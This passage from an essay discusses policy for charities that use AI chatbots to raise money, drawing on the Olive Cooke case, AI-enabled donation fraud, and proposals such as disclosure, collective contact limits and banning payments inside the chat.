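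Cheap persuasion also makes it easier for many charities to overwhelm one person, even if no single charity contacts them too often. In 2015, Olive Cooke, a 92-year-old woman from Bristol who had sold poppies for charity for most of her life, died after receiving huge numbers of appeals. An inquiry found that 99 charities had her details. Her family said the charities were not to blame for her death, but the case led to a review of the whole fundraising system and the creation of the Fundraising Regulator. Each of those charities had to pay for printing and postage. A chatbot that can start conversations costs much less per person, so 99 charities could each have a polite, honest chat with the same lonely person every week.

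Fraud also harms honest charities by reducing the trust they depend on. Scamwatch's *How scammers use technology and AI*, an Australian government guide, warns that AI lets criminals hold several conversations at once and gain the trust of many victims. If donors learn that warm, well-informed strangers who ask for money are often programs run by criminals, it makes sense for them to ignore all such strangers.

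On balance, the evidence supports allowing charities to use these chatbots under rules that put little burden on honest charities. Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot may reduce donations somewhat, but a charity that can raise money only by hiding this has a weak claim to the money. A limit on unsolicited contact would have to cover all charities together. The UK's Fundraising Preference Service does this in part by letting people block messages from charities they name.

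The most useful rule against fraud would ban payments through the chat, since a filter can't tell a fake charity's conversation from a real one. An honest chatbot can ask donors to find the charity's official website themselves and give there. This will lose some donations because it adds a step, but it gives people a simple rule to remember, which is never to pay through a link that a stranger sends in a chat.
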